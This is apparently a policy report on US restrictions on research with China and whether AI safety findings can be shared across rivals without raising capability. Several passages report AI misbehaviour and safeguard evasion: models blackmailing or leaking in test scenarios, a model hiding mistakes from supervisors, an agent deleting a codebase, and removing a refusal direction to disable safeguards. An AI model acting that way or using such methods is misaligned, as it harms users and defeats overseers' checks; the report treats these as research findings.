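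The two associations gave no figures on how often review had caught a dangerous project. They argued against adding complicated new rules because agencies were losing many of the staff who handle research security. Those losses also weaken the associations' case for project-by-project review.

Supporters of openness have better evidence that broad rules discourage lawful work. In 2026, National Institutes of Health (NIH) officials asked some grantees to remove papers with foreign co-authors from their annual progress reports, according to a Science report in SEJ's *US Researchers Face New Limits On Publishing With Foreign Collaborators*. NIH had issued no new formal guidance, and observers said the practice gave scientists a reason to leave foreign co-authors off future papers. The requests weren't limited to Chinese co-authors or to fields with an obvious military use.

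Waivers may not help much. Cole Donovan, a former White House science official now at the advocacy group Stand Up for Science, expects universities to limit their foreign ties and ask for approval only when they must. His group also warned OMB that a single Chinese member could force federally funded Americans out of an international consortium, according to *OMB Proposes Broad Restrictions on International Research* (Zhang, 2026). The Computing Research Association named AI safety consortia among the projects that Americans might have to leave. These could include the standing research network that Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chairs with a Cambridge colleague, at least for Americans who wanted to charge their time to a federal grant.

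Stand Up for Science also thinks OMB's rule could disqualify federally funded research from the fundamental research exclusion. The exclusion doesn't cover research whose participants have accepted certain restrictions for national security reasons, and a ban on foreign partners might count as one. If it did, the professor could need an export licence to show her Chinese student some of their unpublished technical results. This is an advocacy group's reading, and the government could answer that restricting partners doesn't restrict publication.

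### The comments on the grant proposal

Opponents of OMB's proposal often cite the number of public comments. *Proposed Grantmaking Reforms Prompt Huge, Negative Response* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that the government's website showed 496,769 when the comment period closed on 13 July 2026. The number of separate submissions was probably closer to 50,000. Anyone who attaches a file can say how many people it represents, and the website adds that number to its total. *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg* (2026) describes a test on an unrelated proposal that had 310 comments. One comment, sent on behalf of a claimed 999,999 people, raised the total past a million by the next day. A group can honestly send one letter for thousands of members, so the larger figure may include many real opponents, but readers can't tell how many from the total.

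Zhu reports that the Washington Post analysed 50,000 of the comments and found at least 88% against the proposal and about 6% in favour. Most of the supportive comments were copies of one form letter, sent more than 2,300 times. *The Public Rejects OMB's Federal Financial Assistance Rule* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) found 94% opposed, and STAT's *Flood of comments on White House grantmaking overhaul is largely negative* (2026) reported about 95%. All three analyses drew on much the same published comments, so their agreement mainly shows that the analysts classified the comments similarly.

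These figures are weak evidence of opinion on research with China, because the proposal would change so much else. Marcum and Haddad found that about two-thirds of comments objected to political control of grants and more than half to the weakening of scientific peer review. The most cited provision, mentioned in about 6,900 comments, would have political appointees review awards. Groups representing sheriffs, narcotics officers and district attorneys also objected because they worried that unclear federal expectations could interfere with public safety, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The count of opponents could therefore include people who want to ban all research with China.

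People who comment on federal rules also aren't a random sample of the public. Form letters made up only about 16% of the comments, but campaigns produced some of the others too. In *Add Your Comment*, the American Physical Society offered members an online tool that turned their answers into a letter, and told them that unique comments were the most effective.

Stuart Shapiro, a former OMB official, told STAT that no administration would let comment totals affect its decision. The content of the comments matters more, because OMB has to respond to substantive objections and opponents could sue if it doesn't. Research organisations' positions are also clearer than the totals. COGR, the association of research universities, sent 153 pages and asked OMB to withdraw the whole proposal. More than 60 higher-education associations joined the American Council on Education (ACE) in that request,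 according to ACE's *Higher Education Groups Warn OMB Rule Would Shift Grant Decisions* (2026). AAU (2026) asked for a substantially revised draft.

### The Quincy guidelines

Simon and Wagner want scientists to decide which fields are too risky for joint work with China, an approach they call "smart openness". In the Quincy Institute's *Community Guidelines for Smart Openness In US Research Collaboration*, they propose judging each field by the kind of harm that could result, its likelihood and its severity.

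| Category | Risk | Who could take part | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Low in all three respects | Anyone | Pure mathematics, climate science, earthquake research |
| Yellow | Elevated in at least one | Allies, and perhaps others after review | Computer vision, quantum computing |
| Red | High in two or more, or potentially catastrophic | Americans only, or people with clearance | Autonomous targeting, research on Ebola and smallpox |

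Scientific societies would convene expert panels to classify fields, and a standing panel would review the classifications every year. Government officials could provide intelligence about threats but wouldn't decide technical classifications. University research security officers would assess each yellow project using shared criteria, consulting agencies where necessary. An outside body would keep a register of these projects, recording the partners and general topic but not the details, and rules would prohibit using the register for enforcement.

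Simon and Wagner leave unclear whether Chinese scientists could join yellow projects. In one passage they limit the category to allies, such as Britain and Australia, but in another they urge Americans to work with China wherever it leads the world. The answer would matter a great deal for AI, because they place AI and machine learning in the red category for now but suggest that theoretical machine learning and language processing might move to yellow or green. They don't say where alignment belongs.

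The professor's project would therefore be rated red, and her Chinese colleague could not take part, until an expert panel changed the rating. Export law is less strict and allows the project. The guidelines are voluntary, so even a green or yellow rating wouldn't override NSF's ban.

The House Select Committee on China would probably object that scientists would judge their own fields and that officials couldn't use the register to punish violations. Simon, however, doesn't trust the government's lists. According to 凤凰网, he expects Moolenaar to get more institutions added to them now that NSF bans work with everyone listed. His concern is reasonable, since the committee wants to extend the ban to Tsinghua and Peking University.

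### An exemption for alignment alone

Someone who wants all basic research to stay open has reason to distrust an exemption for alignment research. Anyone who asks for one accepts that the government may close other basic research unless each field makes its own case. Kivelson would gain nothing from the exemption, and alignment researchers would have less reason to support him once their own work was exempt.

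A special exemption could also leave out research that later turns out to be useful for safety. In the 1990s the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field developed a method called sparse coding to explain how the brain represents images. Interpretability researchers now use a method derived from it to separate the concepts inside a language model. No official could have recognised the original work as AI safety research, but a rule that protected all publishable research would have covered it.

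An alignment exemption would also require officials to decide what counts as safety. Under the present exclusion, they mainly need to know whether a team is free to publish its results and intends to. Under an exemption, they would have to judge whether a study of how models follow instructions, for example, was meant to make the models safer or more useful. The Computing Research Association already fears political decisions of this kind. It warned that OMB's plan to let appointees overrule scientific reviewers could discourage AI safety research if an administration disliked the subject. Such an administration could also define safety narrowly, for instance by excluding work on bias.

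These objections are weaker if general openness is no longer available. A safety researcher facing NSF's ban might prefer a narrow exemption to none, even if it didn't help physicists. Many supporters of openness already distinguish between subjects. AAU and APLU single out global health as an area where work with China benefits Americans, and Simon and Wagner would leave climate science open while restricting much of AI.

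### Whether frontier AI is still basic research

The case for openness assumes that scientists do basic research at universities, publish it, and leave others to find uses for it years later. Much of the research on the most capable AI systems is no longer done this way. Stanford University's AI Index found that companies produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. Kivelson's point about Stanford's ban on most proprietary research doesn't apply to a company whose methods are trade secrets. A company can also use a basic discovery, such as a new training method, in a product within months.

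Supporters can answer that grant rules apply mainly to universities and that opening basic research wouldn't require any company to reveal its secrets. The professor's project also fits the older pattern well, since she is an academic studying a public model.

But this answer leaves out much alignment research. Some safety problems may appear only in the strongest models, which companies keep closed, and researchers may need confidential access to study them. A rule that protects publishable university work would not let an American company share findings from such studies with a Chinese laboratory before publication, even if both had models with the same fault.

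## The case for treating alignment and interpretability findings as a public good

When two companies in rival countries have models with the same fault, each is safer if the other fixes it. Supporters therefore think governments should let safety findings cross borders, and perhaps pay for the research, even if those governments restrict other work on AI. Supporters have to explain why safety findings should be treated differently, but they don't have to defend open research in physics or chemistry.

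### The two tests

Economists call something a public good if it is non-rivalrous, meaning that one party can use it without leaving less for others, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can easily stop others from using it. A stable climate is one example. Ocean fish are non-excludable but rivalrous, since a fish that one crew catches is gone for the rest. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) gives academic journals as an example of a club good, which is non-rivalrous but excludable. A private good, such as oil, is both rivalrous and excludable.

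A published alignment method is a public good because nobody can be excluded from using it and one group's use leaves no less for others. If a team at Berkeley publishes a way to stop models from tampering with software tests, a laboratory in Shanghai can use it the next day and the Berkeley team loses nothing. The laboratory still needs scarce chips and engineers to apply the method.

An unpublished tool is a club good, because a company can share its interpretability software with a partner and still keep it, but can also refuse to share. A trained model is a club good while its developer keeps the weights secret, and close to a public good once anyone can download them. The term "public good" only describes who can use something, so releasing the weights may still be unwise, for example if they help amateurs attack a power grid.

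A researcher's skill is closer to a private good. An interpretability expert who spends the summer in Beijing can't also spend it in Boston, and her employer or a consular officer can keep her from going. She can teach others, but only a few at a time.

Test questions are harder to classify. If the Chinese colleague in the hypothetical project publishes his test questions, developers may train their models on them, deliberately or by accident, and the questions will reveal less. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) recommends keeping evaluation material secure so that developers can't game the evaluations.

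US export law already exempts published methods. Research security rules mainly affect unpublished tools, confidential models and skilled people, none of which is both non-rival and non-excludable, as a public good must be. The definition of a public good therefore supports publishing findings more than it supports the disputed joint work.

Blomquist and colleagues address this problem by distinguishing the public good from the tools that help provide it. The good might be safe and controllable AI, and a tool can contribute to it even if the tool is secret or scarce. For example, a Chinese laboratory that fixes a dangerous model without sharing its method also protects people in Canada.

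### The argument step by step

Put this way, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI failure in one country can harm people in others.
2. The least careful developer may largely determine how much risk everyone faces.
3. Sharing a safety finding costs the sharer little.
4. Governments should therefore permit such sharing, or fund it.

Harm from AI can cross borders. Someone can use a model built in one country to attack computers in another, and nobody can recall open weights once people have copied them. The 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) adds that an accident in one country could make people worldwide uneasy about AI, as happened with nuclear energy. But many failures stay local. The Consensus also mentions an AI agent that deleted a software company's entire codebase in July 2025, which mostly hurt that company.

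The least careful developer determines the risk for some types of danger but not others. Some problems have a weakest link, according to Blomquist and colleagues. A disease can spread from any country that fails to notice it, so every country needs some ability to detect outbreaks. Other problems need one breakthrough that everyone can then adopt, such as a mathematical way to prove that a model will behave as intended. Others depend on combined effort, as when countries that made or used ozone-destroying chemicals had to limit them together.

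An American team could make a breakthrough alone and publish it. But if safety depends most on the least careful developer, publication may not be enough, because that developer may lack the skill or motivation to apply the findings. The argument doesn't assume that this developer is Chinese, and a Chinese group could equally be the one with a method to share.

The weakest premise is that sharing findings has little downside. Some safety methods also make models more capable, so the downside depends on the area of research.

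The conclusion also combines two different policies, public funding for safety research and permission to work with listed institutions. Companies pay for safety research but capture only part of its benefit, so Blomquist and colleagues expect them to do too little of it. This is a good reason for public funding, but it is not a reason to permit work with listed institutions unless joint work achieves something that separate work and publication would not.

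### Lessons from climate, nuclear safety and health

Blomquist's 15 co-authors include people from Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment, Tsinghua University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University. They didn't all agree with every point, and they recommend further research rather than particular policies. Much of their paper is about what people working on AI can learn from earlier global problems.

Climate change shows why countries underinvest in shared benefits. Each country pays for its own emissions cuts while everyone gains, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. Poorer countries also feared that emissions limits would slow their industrialisation, which led to the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" in the UN climate convention. Blomquist and colleagues think developing countries may have similar worries about AI safety requirements.

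Nuclear safety developed mainly through national regulation. The 1979 Three Mile Island accident led to safety improvements in the United States that later contributed to international standards. AI safety might follow the same path, starting with national or regional rules that make clear who is responsible. Two countries could then begin sharing findings without waiting for a global treaty.

Data on an outbreak in one country helps every other country prepare, and medical knowledge becomes more useful as more people contribute to it. But governments can agree that something is a public good and still not provide it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the world failed to supply enough medical equipment or distribute vaccines fairly.

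These comparisons are less helpful on military and commercial rivalry. Sharing a way to track influenza seldom makes a rival's army stronger. Blomquist and colleagues acknowledge that AI can be different, and call this the "safety-capability paradox". Better interpretability, for example, might help people supervise a model and also help them build a riskier one. Elsewhere they list interpretability tools among the work that might be credibly separated from capability, so they don't seem to have settled the question for interpretability.

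Another concern is "safety-washing", in which developers describe ordinary improvements in capability as safety work. Treating safety as everyone's responsibility could take pressure off the few companies and governments that create most of the risk. A company that has to give away its safety research may also decide to do less of it.

Their suggestions include sharing findings through trusted intermediaries, or disclosing a method's main principles while protecting sensitive details. These measures would be much narrower than an exemption for all alignment research.

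### What scientists have signed

Prominent scientists from China and the West have endorsed parts of this argument. At the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), held near Oxford, they called safety a global public good and said they wanted "advances in safety shared widely" (IDAIS, 2023).

The *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the IDAIS meeting in Venice, comes closest to asking for special treatment. Its signatories asked governments to "carve out" AI safety as a field in which scientists from rival countries could cooperate, separate from competition over capabilities. They also proposed international funds for safety research that would grow to a significant fraction of the world's spending on AI research and development. They didn't mention visas, export controls or grant conditions.

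IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the Venice signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, and Sam Bowman of Anthropic. The chief scientist of Zhipu AI and the director of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence also signed. Both organisations were on the Entity List within seven months.

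The London signatories in 2026 focused on keeping dangerous capabilities from attackers. Tsinghua University reports that they asked states to coordinate on prevention and strengthen the safeguards on frontier models. That goal is compatible with sharing safety methods, but it also gives officials a reason to check what else a method might help someone do.

The two Singapore documents set out research priorities and discuss sharing under the heading "areas of mutual interest". In 2025, Song and colleagues defined these as research and information that "developers would find it in their self-interest to share widely". Their example was Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate on safety information.

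The 2026 definition by Bengio and colleagues is weaker because it describes research and information that carry "minimal downside risks" when shared or worked on jointly. A developer could accept that definition without expecting to gain anything from sharing. Bengio and colleagues also limit their general claim about mutual interest to work outside "areas of sensitive intellectual property".

The areas they label this way include:

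- thresholds for unacceptable risk
- filters that remove harmful material from training data
- shared reporting of incidents
- hardware that could verify international agreements
- standards for AI agents

The document doesn't apply the label to interpretability or to methods of training models to be honest, although it says it hasn't marked every example. It is therefore better evidence of agreement on sharing incident reports than on sharing the hypothetical project's findings.

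More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the 2026 document, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, which has been on the Entity List since 2019. A researcher from the Beijing Academy contributed to the 2025 edition a month after his institution joined the list. The 2025 contributors gave their own views, not necessarily those of their employers, so their participation did not commit any company or government to share anything.

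### Two developers and one safety method

A small example with invented numbers shows when giving away a method would make the giver safer. Developers A and B each release one powerful model this year. A's model has a 2% chance of causing a disaster and B's has a 10% chance. The two chances are independent, and a disaster from either model hurts both developers equally.

A avoids harm only if neither model fails, which has a probability of 0.98 × 0.90 = 0.882. Its total risk is therefore 11.8%, most of it from B's model. Even if A made its own model perfectly safe, it would still face a 10% risk.

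A already uses a method that would cut the risk from B's model by 40%, to 6%. If A shares the method and B changes nothing else, A's chance of avoiding harm rises to 0.98 × 0.94 = 0.921, and its risk falls to 7.9%. Sharing the method reduces A's risk by 3.9 percentage points, more than twice as much as eliminating the risk from its own model would.

But B might respond by moving faster. If it releases two models instead of one, each with a 6% risk, the chance that at least one causes a disaster is 11.6%. A's total risk is then 13.4%, higher than if A had kept the method to itself. A might also rush its own work because it has lost part of its lead.

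| What happens | Risk from A's work | Risk from B's work | A's total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A keeps the method | 2% | 10% | 11.8% |
| A shares it, and B changes nothing else | 2% | 6% | 7.9% |
| A shares it, and B releases two models | 2% | 11.6% | 13.4% |
| A shares it, then rushes to stay ahead | 7% | 6% | 12.6% |

When the risks are small, sharing helps A as long as (1 − r) × s is less than 1. Here r is the fraction of the risk that the method removes from each model, and s is the number of models B releases divided by the number it would have released had A not shared. If the method removes 40% of the risk, A's gain disappears once B releases about 1.7 times as many models. If B's pace doesn't change, A's own risk can rise from 2% to about 6% before the gain disappears.

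B is most likely to speed up if fear of an accident was holding it back. Bengio and colleagues report that safety concerns have become a leading obstacle to the adoption of AI agents, so better safety methods could well speed deployment up. But in this example, s increases only with the release of more models that could cause a disaster, not with wider use of ordinary agents.

The gain from sharing also depends on how far the harm spreads. If only one in ten of B's disasters reached A, A would lower its risk by about 0.4 points by sharing, and by about 2 points by making its own model perfectly safe. In that case, a careful developer would do better to work on its own model first.

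B also has to use the method. Bengio and colleagues think existing methods would probably have prevented some recent incidents, which suggests that developers don't always apply the methods they have. They also say it is unclear how much practical value interpretability techniques add beyond simpler ones. For a typical interpretability finding, r could be much smaller than 40%.

People who want to slow China's AI could accept this arithmetic and still oppose sharing, because they would expect a shared method to speed up Chinese developers a good deal. Supporters of sharing would expect it mainly to make Chinese models safer.

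### Secrecy, free-riding and security law

One objection is that developers and governments can keep safety findings secret, so the findings are excludable and don't meet the definition of a public good. This is true of unpublished findings. Blomquist and colleagues reply that the secrecy may be temporary, because AI safety researchers have usually published early drafts and open-source code. A delay still matters, because one side gets no protection from a safety method until the other side has it.

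An unpublished finding is a club good rather than a public good, because its owner can exclude others from using it. Supporters of sharing can accept this objection and still argue that the owner may be safer if others have the finding too. Their argument relies on harm from unsafe AI crossing borders.

Free-riding is a more practical problem. Suppose B had planned safety work that would have cut its risk from 10% to 7%, leaving A with a total risk of 8.9%. If B cancels that work because it expects to receive A's method, B's risk is 6% and A's total risk is 7.9%. Sharing the method then lowers A's total risk by only about one percentage point. If B used the method and also did its own work, and the two reductions multiplied, A's total risk would fall to 6.1%. A therefore has reason to ask B for something in return, such as B's test results.

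Sharing can be rational even when others free-ride. The economist Mancur Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough from a public good to provide it alone. A is such a member if a one-point cut in its risk is worth more to it than what it loses by sharing. Blomquist and colleagues think great powers might provide some AI safety this way, but they warn that uncoordinated action could still encourage a race.

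A public good can still be subject to security law. National defence is the standard textbook example of a public good, and governments keep much of the work behind it secret. A government could accept that everyone benefits from safe AI, fund alignment research at home, and publish the results while barring all work with listed institutions.

Supporters have a good answer when the other developer needs more help than a paper can give. A government that blocks that help would accept a risk to its own citizens, and its officials should weigh that risk against what the other side might learn. They could do this case by case, through licences or waivers, without exempting the whole field.

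## Which safety findings can be shared without raising capability or revealing secrets

Some researchers would let scientists share safety work with a rival country in some areas but not others. They think safety projects differ so much that one rule for the whole field would be too strict or too loose. Deciding what to share is then largely a technical matter of whether a particular kind of work can make the other side's AI safer without also making it more capable or giving away a secret.

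### Four risks and four areas

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, set out this view in the most detail. They describe four risks of joint safety research with a rival:

- It could make the world's most capable models more capable still.
- It could help the rival catch up, even if the best models stay the same.
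- It could expose secrets, such as the layout of computer networks that a team studies to estimate the danger from AI cyberattacks.
- It could give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in shared software.

They apply these risks to four areas of research: verification, protocols, infrastructure and evaluation.

Verification means checking a claim about an AI system. Suppose a company says it trained a model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. An inspector can check this without seeing the training data, code or weights. The inspector counts 10,000 chips, each capable of at most 10¹⁵ operations a second, and confirms that training lasted 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The chips can't have done more than 10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 8.64 × 10⁶ = 8.64 × 10²⁵ operations, so the claim is true if the company used no other chips.

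Other methods check different claims. A developer can save copies of a model during training so that a checker can confirm which data went into it, by rerunning short stretches of the training to see whether one copy leads to the next. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a specification, though in 2025 Bucknall and colleagues considered it far too weak for language models. Watermarks are hidden patterns that identify text or images as AI-generated.

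Verification research seldom makes AI more capable, because it checks what a developer already claims, but it can expose secrets. An inspector may see a data centre's security systems, and people who design tamper-proof chips need to know a lot about existing chips. A partner could also build a flaw into a verification tool and use it later to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying people who find flaws.

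Protocols are written procedures for developing and testing AI. For example, a safety framework states what a company will do if its model shows a dangerous ability, and an incident standard defines which failures developers should report. These documents mostly contain knowledge that both sides already have. Some Chinese protocols are public. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2026. Governments and companies sometimes use international standards to favour their own products, but Bucknall and colleagues think Chinese organisations do this only occasionally.

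Infrastructure includes software for running safety tests, such as the British government's Inspect, and computers that several countries might share. The software carries little risk of exposing secrets. Shared computers are riskier because a partner could use them for other purposes, although each side could watch what the other was doing.

Evaluation means testing what a model can do or tends to do. Testers often use techniques to get a model's best performance, and these can be valuable in themselves. For example, telling models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their reasoning models.

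Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification research and protocols are easier areas for cooperation than infrastructure and evaluation, though they don't advise against cooperating on the last two. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites their work and takes a similar but slightly more permissive approach, adding certain risk evaluations to the areas where rivals gain from working together.

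Bucknall and colleagues didn't compare the benefits of each area, so the areas they judged safest may not be the most useful. For example, a shared definition of an AI incident doesn't show a developer how to stop a model from deceiving people. They also didn't assess interpretability or methods of training models to behave well, the subjects most relevant to the hypothetical project.

### RAND's case for avoiding technical topics

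*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, is more cautious. It argues that safety technology is often dual use, meaning it can be used for protection but also for harmful, military or competitive ends.

Some methods work equally well for any goal. A developer can train a model on people's ratings to make it respect freedom or to make it repeat Communist Party ideology. A developer can also use a test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks to train a model to carry them out. Research into how models work can also lead to better ways to build them.

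RAND also worries about methods that only make a model more reliable. China's army might put a more reliable model into weapons that it would otherwise have considered too risky, and the model might still fail in a crisis. American officials once had a similar concern about giving Pakistan better locks for its nuclear weapons.

RAND accepts that Chinese researchers would eventually make most of the same discoveries on their own, but argues that even a few months' lead could matter if AI progress became much faster. It therefore prefers discussing nontechnical topics with China, such as risk management, red lines and incident reporting. The United States could also learn from these discussions, because China already requires developers to report incidents.

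RAND agrees with Bucknall and colleagues about protocols but not about verification, which Bucknall and colleagues favour even though it is technical. RAND has nevertheless publicly released its own work on verification, including *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025).

### Whether interpretability has led to more efficient models

RAND says interpretability discoveries have inspired more efficient model designs in a few cases. Such designs would help Chinese developers, who have trouble buying advanced chips. The best-known case, and probably one RAND had in mind, is H3, a design developed mainly by Stanford researchers.

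For *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), researchers at Anthropic investigated how language models compute their answers, partly to make the models safer. They studied transformers, the design behind most language models. A transformer reads text as tokens (words or parts of words) and uses a mechanism called attention to look back at earlier tokens.

The Anthropic researchers focused on parts of the model called induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of the sequence A B C A B. Earlier parts of the model record which token came before each token. The induction head uses this record to find the token that followed B last time, and predicts C. The researchers had preliminary evidence that induction heads account for most of a model's ability to learn from its prompt.

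Attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. State space models need less computation because they carry a running summary forward, but they were worse at language. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) used two puzzles related to induction heads to find out why. In one, a model had to recall which token had followed a special marker. A small attention model scored 100%, while two existing state space models scored 35.6% and 6.8%.

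Fu and colleagues then designed H3 to remember tokens and compare them, and it scored 100%. On ordinary web text, its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 21.0, close to the 20.6 of a transformer of similar size and better than the 24.0 and 24.9 of the older state space models. In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) developed the idea further and based some of their tests on the same interpretability research. Their design matched a transformer of 335 million parameters (learned numbers) while using 20% less computing for training.

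RAND's claim is therefore correct, but interpretability helped Fu and colleagues only to identify what the older models lacked. They based the H3 layer itself on state space models and on linear attention, which needs less computation than standard attention. Their second puzzle, which asks a model to recall the value paired with a key, is also older than the Anthropic research. *Zoology* (2023) cites work from 2014 that used it to test neural networks, so somebody might well have found the same weakness without studying induction heads.

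Newer designs also soon overtook H3. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025) reports that a more flexible method replaced H3's fixed construction a year later, although H3's fast code influenced later software. In *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, an online discussion of H3, one commenter said that no such advance had lasted in larger models. A commenter on *a rocket interpretability analogy* likewise doubted that interpretability has made "any major counterfactual contribution to capabilities".

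These doubts are a little less convincing now that large models use related designs. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, released in September 2025, combines ordinary attention with more efficient layers from the same broad family as H3. Interpretability was at most one of many influences on that family. The papers were public from the start, so a ban on Chinese co-authors would not have kept the ideas out of China.

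### Training from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a much stronger example of a safety method that also made models more useful. People compare pairs of answers from a model, and a second model learns to predict which answer people will prefer. Developers then train the first model to give answers that the second rates highly.

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2017, partly because people find it hard to write down exactly what they want an AI system to do. They tried it on simulated robots and video games. OpenAI used it to improve summaries in 2020 and applied it to its language model GPT-3 in early 2022. People preferred the answers of an RLHF-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The trained models also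 invented facts less often and, when asked to be respectful, wrote less toxic text. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained in a similar way.

RLHF probably gave these models little new knowledge, and their scores on some standard tests fell slightly. But it made them follow instructions, which helped turn them into a successful product. A government that worries about economic or military competition would reasonably count that as a gain in capability. An official reviewing the 2017 paper would have had trouble predicting that gain from its experiments with robots and video games.

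Chinese researchers have also improved the safety side of the method. In 2023 a team at Peking University published Safe RLHF, making it available to developers anywhere. It uses separate models to judge whether an answer is helpful and whether it is harmful.

### Whether safety and capability scores move together

*Safetywashing* (2024) found that models' scores on many safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, correlated strongly with their general capability. A developer could therefore build a more capable model and report its higher safety scores as progress on safety.

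*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability rankings than to one another. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the relationship with capability was strongly negative. One common bias test behaved more like a reasoning test, probably because models had to notice when a passage didn't contain the answer. The main exceptions were tests of whether models refuse harmful requests or wrongly refuse harmless ones. The results were similar for older and newer models.

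The choice of score can also change how closely a safety test tracks general capability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, which tests whether models can tell if records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. Its headline score correlated at 0.76 with a test of general knowledge, where 1 would mean that both ranked the models identically. The share of harmless records that a model correctly recognised correlated at only 0.16 with the same test. A program that called every record unsafe would have beaten five of the 21 models on the headline score.

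Wang and colleagues also gave models fictional situations in which they could blackmail someone or leak information. More knowledgeable models tended to behave less safely (a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safe behaviour), but this link weakened when the researchers tested more models.

These studies compare different models, so they can't show what would happen if a developer adopted a particular safety method. To find out, researchers have to test a model before and after applying the method. *Safety Tax* (Huang et al., 2025) found that reasoning models became worse at reasoning after being trained to refuse harmful requests. RLHF had the opposite effect, which suggests that officials need to judge each method separately. They also shouldn't use a benchmark's name to decide whether a project counts as safety research.

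### Grading five kinds of output

The grades below cover outputs a Western team might share with a Chinese partner and are based on the four risks. They reflect what the partner could do with each output, not whether current law allows the exchange.

| Output | Could it raise capability? | Could it reveal secrets? | Could it help someone do harm? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published interpretability paper | Occasionally | No | Occasionally | Share |
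| Code for the paper | Occasionally | If the team wrote it for a closed model | If it can disable safeguards | Share after a check |
| Evaluation set for dangerous skills | Yes | Often | Yes | Withhold the questions |
| Results on an unreleased model | Sometimes | Yes | Sometimes | Decide case by case |
| Verification protocol | Rarely | In some hardware details | By helping people evade it | Share and develop together |

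Chinese developers can read a published interpretability paper whether or not it has a Chinese co-author. Such papers sometimes help people build better models, as happened with H3, but the known gains are small. The person who started the online discussion of H3 also expected it to have little effect, but saw such side effects as a strong argument against publishing most good interpretability research. They also considered publication extremely valuable and were unsure whether it was worth the risk. One commenter was particularly worried about studies of what models know about their own situation, because someone could use the results to increase that awareness. The professor's study of how a model detects a test is a similar kind of study. Another commenter replied that researchers could probably learn as much by observing how models behave. If the worry is justified, it is a reason to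 withhold the professor's paper from everyone, not only from Chinese scientists.

Code should be checked before it is shared because people can use it without fully understanding the method. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open-weight models and found that a single pattern in each model's computations largely controlled its refusals. Removing the pattern made the model answer harmful requests. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) warns that interpretability tools could be used to remove safeguards in this way or to make models better at deception. Someone outside the project should check whether the code could be used for either purpose, and whether it reveals the design of a closed model. The best objection is that a skilled reader can often rewrite the program from the paper. A large Chinese laboratory probably could, so the check on misuse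 would mainly delay amateurs.

An evaluation set for dangerous skills is much riskier to share. Suppose it contains 500 exercises in breaking into practice computers, with a program that detects success. A developer could train a model on them by letting it make thousands of attempts and rewarding each success. Questions about biological or chemical weapons may also contain sensitive information. The partner could instead have its model tested on a secure system that hides the questions and returns only a score. Bucknall and colleagues report that early trials suggest this is feasible.

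The strongest argument for sharing these evaluations is that a developer without good tests might release a dangerous model by mistake. The Singapore Consensus warned in July 2026 that some developers were close to releasing open-weight models that could substantially help someone make biological weapons. That risk is a good reason to offer to test Chinese developers' models, but the developers may not trust a score if they can't inspect the questions. They may also be unwilling to let foreigners test an unreleased model.

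Results on an unreleased model can be worth sharing without the details. If an American company found that its new model hid mistakes from its supervisors, it could warn Chinese developers to look for the same fault without revealing much. To repeat the test, however, the developers would need to know how the company set up the model and got it to show its abilities. The Singapore Consensus calls for evaluation reports to include this information, but Bucknall and colleagues consider it sensitive. Joint testing would reveal more, because outside testers may need special access to the model. The American and British governments tested OpenAI's o1 together in 2024, but they are close allies.

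A company or government should therefore decide case by case how much to share, and should normally be willing to give a short warning. But a short warning may not be enough. Serious faults may appear first in unreleased models, and a rival that receives no evidence might suspect that the warning was meant to slow it down.

A verification protocol is the best candidate for joint work because both sides have to trust it. People at the leading companies also want such tools. In 2026, more than 1,000 of their employees asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development, according to *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*.

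*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that verification research could teach people to evade the checks, or that someone could misuse the methods. A government might, for example, use tools for monitoring AI research to watch scientists it distrusts. Evasion is a real danger, but two countries can't base an agreement on a method that stops working once either of them understands it. They could publish the protocol and test it together while keeping their chip designs secret. Some proposed devices would make this easier because they don't depend on the design of the chips they monitor.

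## What the restrictions have done to joint research so far

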